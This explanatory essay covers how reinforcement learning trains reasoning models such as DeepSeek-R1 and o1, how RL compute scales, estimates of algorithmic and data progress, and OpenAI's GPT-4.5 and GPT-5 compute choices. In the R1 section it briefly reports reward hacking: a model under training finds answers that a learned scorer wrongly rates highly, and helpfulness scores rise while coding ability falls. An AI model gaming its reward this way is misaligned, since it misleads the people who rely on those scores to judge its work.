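A is the answer's advantage. Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and four sampled solutions end in 408, 398, 418 and 308. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two of the four had been right, the advantages would have been 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

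The program then adjusts the weights to increase the average of ρᵢAᵢ, where ρᵢ is the adjusted model's probability of answer i divided by the probability under the model that wrote the answer. This makes the solution ending in 408 more likely and the other three less likely. Limiting ρ, often to between 0.8 and 1.2, stops one lucky answer from changing the model too much. A small penalty also keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

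Every token of the successful solution gets the same advantage, including any that contributed nothing. The method works because, over many thousands of questions, useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer, in order to credit each token more precisely. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and its prediction is hard to make when the model may later abandon a mistaken approach and start again. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek found that a carefully tuned PPO performed nearly as well as the group-relative method, so the newer method's main benefit is that it needs less memory, compute and tuning.

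### What o1 and R1 achieved

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in programming contests and among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. It credits reinforcement learning that taught the model to use a chain of thought well, meaning the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI didn't otherwise explain how it trained the model. The new ability was uneven, and ARC Prize found that o1 scored only modestly on its test of abstract puzzles.

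DeepSeek explained much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token. Pretraining this base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, ten times as much as GPT-3's pretraining. Developers normally fine-tune such a model on example answers before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this stage for a first version, R1-Zero, because they suspected that imitating human solutions would keep the model from finding better ones.

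Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. Simple rules gave one reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. Guo and colleagues avoided scoring answers with a neural network, because a model under training tends to find answers that such a network wrongly scores highly.

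R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Part of the late improvement came from doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped.

R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese and followed instructions poorly. The team made the final R1 by adding readable examples, more fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning. R1 handled general requests much better than R1-Zero, but its AIME score of 79.8 percent was hardly different. o1 scored 79.2 percent. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 75 percent and o1 80 percent, so the models had not simply memorised old problems.

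R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour that comes to $202,000, and the later stages brought the total to $294,000. This famously low figure covers only the training done on top of an already pretrained model, and it leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. At the same rental price, pretraining would have cost a little over $5 million.

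### Why pretraining had to come first

A model can learn from its successes only if it has some. If it solves a question with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer among 16 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

When p is 15.6 percent, R1-Zero's starting average on AIME, 93 percent of groups contain a right answer. When p is one in 10,000, only about one group in 600 does, and the rest use compute without improving the model. A network with random weights would have practically no chance of writing a correct solution to a competition problem, so training would never begin to improve it.

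Pretraining supplies the first successes. Guo and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in its training text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up some of their reasoning indirectly. To test whether the method depends on this, the team applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that had come out before o1. After about 10,000 steps the model solved 22.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9 percent for a conventionally fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning therefore worked without any examples from o1, but it worked less well on a small model. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47 percent after a similar number of steps, still far behind R1-Zero. (Imitating R1's answers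 took the same model to 72.6 percent, so for small models distillation is the better bargain.)

These models differ in more than size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. But *DeepSeekMath* also suggests that the starting model matters. It applied the group-relative method to a 7-billion-parameter model in early 2024 and raised the scores on four tests by only four to six points. R1 used the same method almost a year later. The main difference was the starting model, though its training also involved more practice and strict rules for the rewards.

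The learning algorithm also mattered. DeepSeek gave the same base model a more conventional post-training, and that version solved 39.2 percent of the AIME problems, about half as many as R1. Pretraining had created an overhang, an ability to reason that ordinary methods used badly, and a new training signal made better use of it with little extra compute. This gives some support to the view that a better learning algorithm can bring large gains on existing machines. But the algorithm is hardly the simple, self-sufficient core of intelligence that some researchers hope to find, since it depended on pretraining that used ten times GPT-3's compute.

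Guo and colleagues describe the potential for reasoning as already present in the pretrained model, which raises the question of whether reinforcement learning adds anything new. Khatri and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that the ProRL study found that prolonged reinforcement learning gave a small model solution strategies that its base model lacked. If so, reinforcement learning can do more than select among the strategies a model already has, though it still has to start from them.

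### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning scales as predictably as pretraining, using more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the standard run on an 8-billion-parameter model, A was 0.61, M was about 2,500 chip-hours and B was 1.92. With these values, the model has achieved 89 percent of the possible gain at three times M and 99 percent at ten times M, so another tenfold increase in compute would add only about 1 percent of the possible gain.

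The largest run lasted 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half, with a ceiling of 0.645, closely predicted the second half. A power law fitted to much the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The predictions are for held-out problems from the training collection, so they are weaker evidence of how far the ability carries over to other tasks.

The formula is useful because it distinguishes a method that learns quickly from one that ends up higher. Several choices that practitioners argue about, such as how to average the training signal over answers or how to normalise the advantages, mainly changed the speed. Allowing longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens, raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, but the halfway point came more than four times later. Larger batches had a very similar effect. In a short run, the settings with the lower ceiling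 would therefore have looked better.

Model size raised the ceiling most. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters had a ceiling of 0.71, and it passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Here, too, pretraining compute determined what reinforcement learning could achieve.

One of the larger improvements came from correcting rounding errors. Some chips generate the answers while others update the weights. The two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio ρ. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, the exact rule for turning advantages into updates, also raised it.

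These two results need qualifying. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Nearly all the variants reached the same ceiling, within the error margin of 0.02, and differed mainly in speed. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model here, though it still helped the larger one. Some of the apparent ceilings were therefore probably signs of unstable training, which any of several changes could fix.

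The formula also holds the model and the problems fixed. The runs went through the same collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems several times, and the recipe dropped problems that had become too easy. Some of the levelling off may have occurred because the model had learned all it could from those problems. Khatri and colleagues left the effect of more training data to later work, so their curve doesn't show where the limit lies for a company that can keep adding problems.

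### Ord's case that the returns are poor

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales badly, and that its main benefit has been to let models use longer chains of thought. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, the AIME score rose from roughly 20 to 80 percent with about 100 times as much compute for answering. In the other, it rose only from about 33 to 66 percent with about 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. The second slope is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, fits this estimate, since the score rose from 26 to 88 percent with 10,000 times as much training compute.

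Ord then compared this with pretraining, where compute grew about 100-fold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Earlier estimates suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching one generation of pretraining would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

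Such poor returns were acceptable while reinforcement learning used little compute. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the total. But a chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had already used about as much compute as pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected the other leading companies to get one more jump for little extra compute, after which the easy gains would end.

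The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on a few company charts with unlabelled compute axes, and the slopes may not generalize. In Khatri and colleagues' standard run, going from 20 to 80 percent of the possible gain took only about four times as much compute. This is not the same as raising an AIME score from 20 to 80 percent, and the result comes from a small model on familiar kinds of problems. Still, the gap between factors of 4 and 10,000 suggests that no single ratio of compute to improvement applies across reinforcement learning. In one way, the same experiments give more reason for pessimism than Ord's analysis, because performance levels off when the model and problems are fixed.

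His other claim, that most of the gain comes from longer reasoning, is well supported if it means that most of the gain requires more inference compute. In one comparison he found some improvement at equal length, but a much larger one from chains of thought about 30 times as long. But the training makes the extra length useful. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with 711 tokens. In tests by Guo and colleagues, letting GPT-4o answer 16 times and taking the most common answer used more tokens than R1 did but barely helped, because independent attempts can't correct each other. A developer therefore can't match R1's performance by running an older model for longer, so crediting the gain to inference alone is somewhat misleading.

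Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold software progress a year looks much more optimistic, but it describes how fast methods improve, whereas Ord asked what more compute would achieve with roughly the present methods. It also covers all improvements in software and data, of which post-training is only one part. Both Ord and Epoch AI could be right. The precision fix, for example, was an improvement in method that raised a ceiling extra compute alone would not have moved.

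In 2026, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous twelve months without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely explanation. This weakens Ord's argument that progress will slow because reinforcement learning needs so much compute, although some of the improvement may have come from longer, more expensive answers, as Ord predicted.

### More chips for answers, more problems to practise on

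Reasoning models made inference compute a partial substitute for training compute. At the exchange rate Ord used, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 32 (10^1.5) times as much inference compute. A developer that trained a model for $10 million instead of $100 million would save $90 million, but the extra inference would use up that saving if inference on the $100 million model would have cost more than about $3 million. The substitution therefore suits a few very hard problems. For a popular chatbot, it makes more sense to spend more on training to reduce the inference needed.

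Longer answers raise demand for chips either way, because every question requires the extra computation again. R1 used about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on the competition problems, and leading developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them, according to Ord.

Reinforcement learning also made inference a large part of training. In Khatri and colleagues' smaller runs, 64 of the 80 chips wrote answers and 16 updated the weights. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as writing it, so if both groups were fully occupied, each writing chip performed about a twelfth as many operations as each updating chip. The transformer had removed the need to process tokens one after another in pretraining, but a model that learns from its own answers has to write them one token at a time. Khatri and colleagues reduced the idle time by sending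 updated weights to the writing chips in the middle of an answer. Architectures that generate long answers more efficiently matter more now than they did when models trained only on existing text.

The other new shortage was of training environments, the collections of tasks and automatic checks on which a model practises. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily verify them. It used a trained model to score helpfulness, which no rule can measure. In one run these scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests, so DeepSeek used such scores as rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. Checks existed for software engineering but took too long to run, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning there. On a test of repairing real programs, R1 scored 49.2 percent, only seven points above the conventionally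 trained version.

Building an environment can take a lot of work even for well-defined problems. To turn thousands of contest questions into reliable exercises, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek then discarded the cases that correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed wrong ones. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments. Chips alone can't make up for a lack of environments, because once a model has mastered its exercises, every answer gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the exercises no longer improve the model.

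## GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b: equal compute, five years apart

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. It combines most of the changes described so far, since it is a mixture-of-experts transformer that was trained on far more text per parameter than GPT-3 and trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that it used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, the exam-like benchmark on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent. This comparison implies that software made training 2 to 5 times as efficient each year.

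A rough calculation supports the claim of equal compute. *gpt-oss-20b*, an unofficial report on the model, puts its training at about 210,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, training took about 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 3.15 × 10²³ for GPT-3. But OpenAI divided the compute differently between parameters and text. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, only 3.6 billion of the 20.9 billion parameters are active on each token, about a fiftieth of GPT-3's 175 billion. By the 6ND formula, the model must have trained on about fifty times as much text, or 15 trillion tokens.

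The yearly rate depends on how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the new score. Epoch AI estimates this from the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among GPT models without reasoning training. If the older methods need G times as much compute and the models are 5.2 years apart, the yearly gain is G^(1/5.2). A G of 1,000 would give a 3.8-fold gain a year. The range of 2- to 5-fold a year corresponds to a G between about 40 and 4,000.

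The errors in this comparison partly offset each other. The later GPT models had better data and methods than GPT-3, so some of the gains the curve shows for compute came from software, which makes software progress look too slow. Two other errors make it look too fast. The comparison leaves out the extra inference compute that gpt-oss-20b uses to write out its reasoning before it answers. MMLU also came out in September 2020, a few months after GPT-3, so only the developers of gpt-oss-20b could have prepared their model for it.

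### Matching models and fitting formulas

There are two common ways to estimate the rate from more than one pair of models. The simpler is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute over time, and measure how fast the required compute fell. The other is to fit a formula that relates capability to compute and release date.

Both need a measure of capability that works for models years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, constructed one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

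score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Models that took different tests can then share a scale, as long as enough other models link the tests. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Ho and colleagues then sorted the models into overlapping bands of similar capability and tracked how the compute requirement fell within each band. Across ten bands, the yearly gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. These trends rest on very few models, so a single unusual one can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be an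 efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million.

Aaron Scher also matched models, in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Despite the title, Epoch AI lists his median estimate as 16-fold and his overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Catch-up progress is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. This may be easier than reaching a new capability, since later developers can learn from the earlier model. One commenter on the post objected that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The reply was that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was, although the extra inference compute may make some comparisons unfair.

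The fitted formulas come from earlier work on computer vision. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, studied over a hundred vision models and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the approach to more than 200 language models and found a gain of about 3-fold a year.

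Ho and colleagues fitted a simpler formula to their capability scale:

C = k ln F + b.

F is training compute, k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k within three families of Llama models, because the members of each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore

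e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in k greatly change the estimated gain. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 implies a 4.5-fold gain and a k of 0.12 implies a 12-fold gain. The Llama families' values of k differ by about that much. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 benefits so little from compute. When they estimated k from all the models together, the rate fell to 2.7-fold, but an ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold. The data were largely the same each time, so the choice of method alone can change the answer sevenfold.

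Parker Whitfill raised a more basic objection to the 3-fold estimate. The estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most chips also have the best methods, the formula credits the chips with gains that came from the methods, so it underestimates software progress. If developers with few chips compensate with better data or by copying larger models, it overestimates progress. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, which would turn a 3-fold yearly gain into about 13 percent if the growth rate is measured in logarithms. Anson Ho, who helped produce the estimate, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Estimating k within model families avoids part of the problem. Whitfill's own estimate, with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, is also 3-fold.

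| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Fitted formula | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Fitted formula | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Fitted formula | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Matching | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher | Matching | 16× | 2–200× |
| Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's essay | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× |

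The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Some are confidence intervals, Ho and colleagues' matching range is the spread between bands, and Scher's range is for his overall guess.

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Epoch AI's halving time of eight months with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year and a third estimate of about 3-fold. But the third estimate is based on the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That price can fall without any change in how much compute it takes to train a model.

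Developers may also be improving their models faster on benchmarks than on other work. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models scored slightly higher on the first set, by 0.12 on the capability scale, or two to three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, though a developer could improve its models' scores on both sets without making them much more useful for work that neither set covers.

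*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score a developer can expect after post-training from a given amount of pretraining compute. For four of six tasks, this score was comparatively stable over time, which is a reason to doubt that progress is fast on every task. On such tasks, the best results improve mainly because developers use more compute, even if weaker developers are catching up.

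None of the estimates fully covers post-training, which Anson Ho included in his guess of 10-fold. Results on the capability scale give that guess some support for recent years. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved by 0.35 a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, it contributed 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 a year. That leaves 0.08 before the change and 0.42 after it, which correspond to software gains of about 1.6-fold and 12-fold a year. But the method used to detect the change also found one in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none, and part of the later gain came from longer answers. A rate of several-fold a year is likely, but the evidence for 10-fold is much weaker.

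### What depends on the rate

Since compute and efficiency multiply, one can compare their contributions by taking logarithms. If compute grows 5-fold a year and software improves s-fold, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln s).

At 3-fold software progress, compute accounts for 59 percent of the growth. At 10-fold it accounts for 41 percent, so software becomes the larger contributor. At 2-fold and 50-fold, the ends of Anson Ho's interval, compute's share is 70 and 29 percent respectively.

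The difference would matter most if compute stopped growing. Suppose the next major advance needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Freezing compute would push the advance back from 2.6 years away to 6.3 if software progress is 3-fold a year, and from 1.8 years away to 3 if it is 10-fold. This assumes software would improve just as fast without more chips, which is doubtful if many of its gains grow with the scale of training.

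The rate also determines how quickly a capability spreads. If a model takes $500 million of compute to train today, then after three years of 3-fold annual progress a developer could match it for about $19 million, even if chips got no cheaper. With 10-fold annual progress, the figure is $500,000. This creates a problem for compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. A capability that now needs ten times the threshold would need only the threshold amount after about two years of 3-fold progress, or one year of 10-fold progress. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, connected the usefulness of these thresholds to the old question of whether bigger is always better.

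### The case for better data

Rapid software progress is puzzling because model designs have changed so little. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Both models are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the difference.

The researcher Beren Millidge offers better training data as an explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compares Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 of 2023. He considers their architectures and training setups nearly identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 learned from a larger collection with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge likens Llama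 2 to a child from the jungle and Qwen3 to one whose parents have drilled it for the exam since birth. Llama 2 probably knows more about subjects that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

He also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI developers. Some of that money pays doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which experts wrote their knowledge as explicit rules. To him, the need for so much handmade material suggests that models still lack an essential ability to learn for themselves, so he came to expect general AI somewhat later.

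Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence, and his main example compares data quantity as well as quality because Qwen3's dataset was larger. As a cleaner test, he proposed training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a very similar experiment. It took one published model recipe and one text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained every combination, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

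At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest improved efficiency 12-fold, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved it 3.7-fold. Data accounted for about two thirds of the sum of these gains on a logarithmic scale. If the two gains were independent, together they would improve efficiency about 44-fold. But the reported joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only 15-fold over six years, so the gains either overlap or are hard to measure accurately.

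This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view, but it may not apply to large models. Poor text harms a small model more than a large one, because the small model has less capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. The result may also understate the value of the new recipes, since many of their changes keep very large training runs stable and help little in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

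### Filtering, synthetic text and distillation

The 2019 collection in that experiment, OpenWebText, consisted of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers could train a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model, then run it over a scrape of the whole web. If one page in five is useful for the task, a perfect filter makes training five times as efficient, but a training run of the same length needs five times as much raw text. The best filter also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks consisted mainly of questions in ordinary English.

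Synthetic data can supply text that the web lacks. A model might write a thousand variations of an algebra problem with worked solutions, and a program can discard those with wrong answers. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi series, small models trained heavily on synthetic text, as evidence of how much the training data can improve a model of fixed size.

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but the larger model can also provide the probabilities of all the alternatives, so each token carries more information.

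Compute figures such as the 3 percent for DistilBERT leave out the compute used by the teacher. Training takes more operations per parameter than generating text, but if the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the student, generating each synthetic token still takes more than three times as much compute as training the student on it once. Counting only the student's training then misses about three quarters of the total. The developer can reuse the text for several models, but the first one still requires the full amount. Distillation helps explain why catch-up is so fast, but it doesn't let a developer whose largest run took 10²⁵ FLOP reach a new frontier with another run of the same size.

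### Evidence against a purely data-driven account

If distillation caused most of the progress, excluding distilled models should lower the rate. Ho and colleagues measured 6-fold progress a year without them and 5-fold with them. But developers often don't disclose how they trained a model, so some distilled models may have remained in the sample. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

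*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate about algorithmic progress, describes a large difference in efficiency that involved neither distillation nor targeted data. DeepMind's Gopher models of 2021 matched the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models of 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Ordinary differences in text may well explain the gap, because Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, which did poorly in the experiment with data from different years, and Gopher wasn't trained on it. The gap isn't progress over time, since Gopher was the oldest of the three families. It fits Whitfill's point that some developers have better methods and data than others at any given date.

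Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* points out that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* appears to measure loss on a set of pretraining text. Better data may barely improve that loss, since training on textbooks may help a model answer exam questions without helping it predict forum posts. The 22,000-fold gain that the study tried to explain is also based on loss, so better data may have had little to do with it, even if data explains much of the progress on benchmarks. This could be one reason why Ho and colleagues estimated 6-fold from benchmarks while the earlier estimate from loss was 3-fold, though the models and years also differ.

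Data is probably the largest source of recent benchmark gains at a fixed amount of compute, but it is hard to separate from algorithms. Millidge calls reinforcement learning partly a data breakthrough, because better data gave models the early successes they need to learn from. He also thinks changes in architecture and optimisers have begun to matter more than they did from 2022 to 2024.

### Is scaling dying?

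In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker argues more broadly that the relationship between training compute and performance has become so uncertain that adding compute is no longer a reliable way to make progress. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. According to the essay *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She credits techniques that add little training compute, including distillation, fine-tuning on instructions, and letting a model look up documents.

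These examples show that developers can do much more with a small model than they once could. They are weaker evidence about compute, because a small model can take a lot of it to train. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than twice as much as GPT-3, which has over twenty times as many parameters. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives another example, Llama 3 70B, which took far more compute to train than the equally large Llama 2 70B.

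Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that performance on actual tasks is much more irregular. This is a fair warning about individual models and about abilities that nobody has tested at scale. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found that the best attainable score on a task follows a simple S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, so it may be predictable even when ordinary results are not. The curve flattens near the top, so extra compute there appears to bring little benefit until researchers write a harder test.

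If a new small model beats an old large one, methods have improved, but the new methods might still work better with more compute. Testing that requires comparing models that share a training recipe. In all three Llama families that Ho and colleagues studied, the models trained with more compute were more capable. Several of the alternatives that Hooker recommends also need chips, whether to generate synthetic data or to use more compute at inference. Her evidence makes a good case against judging a model by its size, but a developer with better data would still have reason to buy more chips.

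## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the supply of compute

OpenAI's releases in 2025 looked like support for Hooker's view. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 as OpenAI's largest model so far, and GPT-5 followed in August. GPT-5 was better at many tasks, including coding, but it probably took less compute to train. On the old trend its pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

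### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less

Before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pretraining costs another $400 million, and tripling the post-training another $4 million. With the new reasoning techniques, the $4 million bought at least as much improvement as the $400 million. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these techniques could match the old performance with a tenth of the pretraining, for $22 million in total instead of $202 million.

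This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 cheaply, but OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. A large model generates its practice answers more slowly, which slows reinforcement learning, and OpenAI would have needed many trial runs and more practice problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So OpenAI probably took a smaller model, did as much post-training as it could, and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

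Epoch AI inferred all this from outside OpenAI, and its comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute, including experiments, probably grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

As Ord argued about reinforcement learning, this advantage lasts only while post-training uses little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, so in this example it would match pretraining compute after eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good text or training environments prevented this.

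### Had larger pretraining runs stopped paying?

GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed OpenAI. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes the company found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 text models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, still did at least as well as this relationship predicted. This is only modest evidence that the model was on trend, because the prediction extrapolates from another company's models.

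OpenAI provided better evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code that was not in their training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, log-perplexity, as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. These scores mean that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to at least 45 percent.

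Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. The large run therefore did improve prediction. OpenAI then went back to weaker pretraining and got its improvements from post-training, which this loss doesn't measure. This fits Epoch AI's account well.

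Pretraining has since improved quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used spare chips for a series of larger runs. If so, OpenAI had a compute overhang and was limited by technique.

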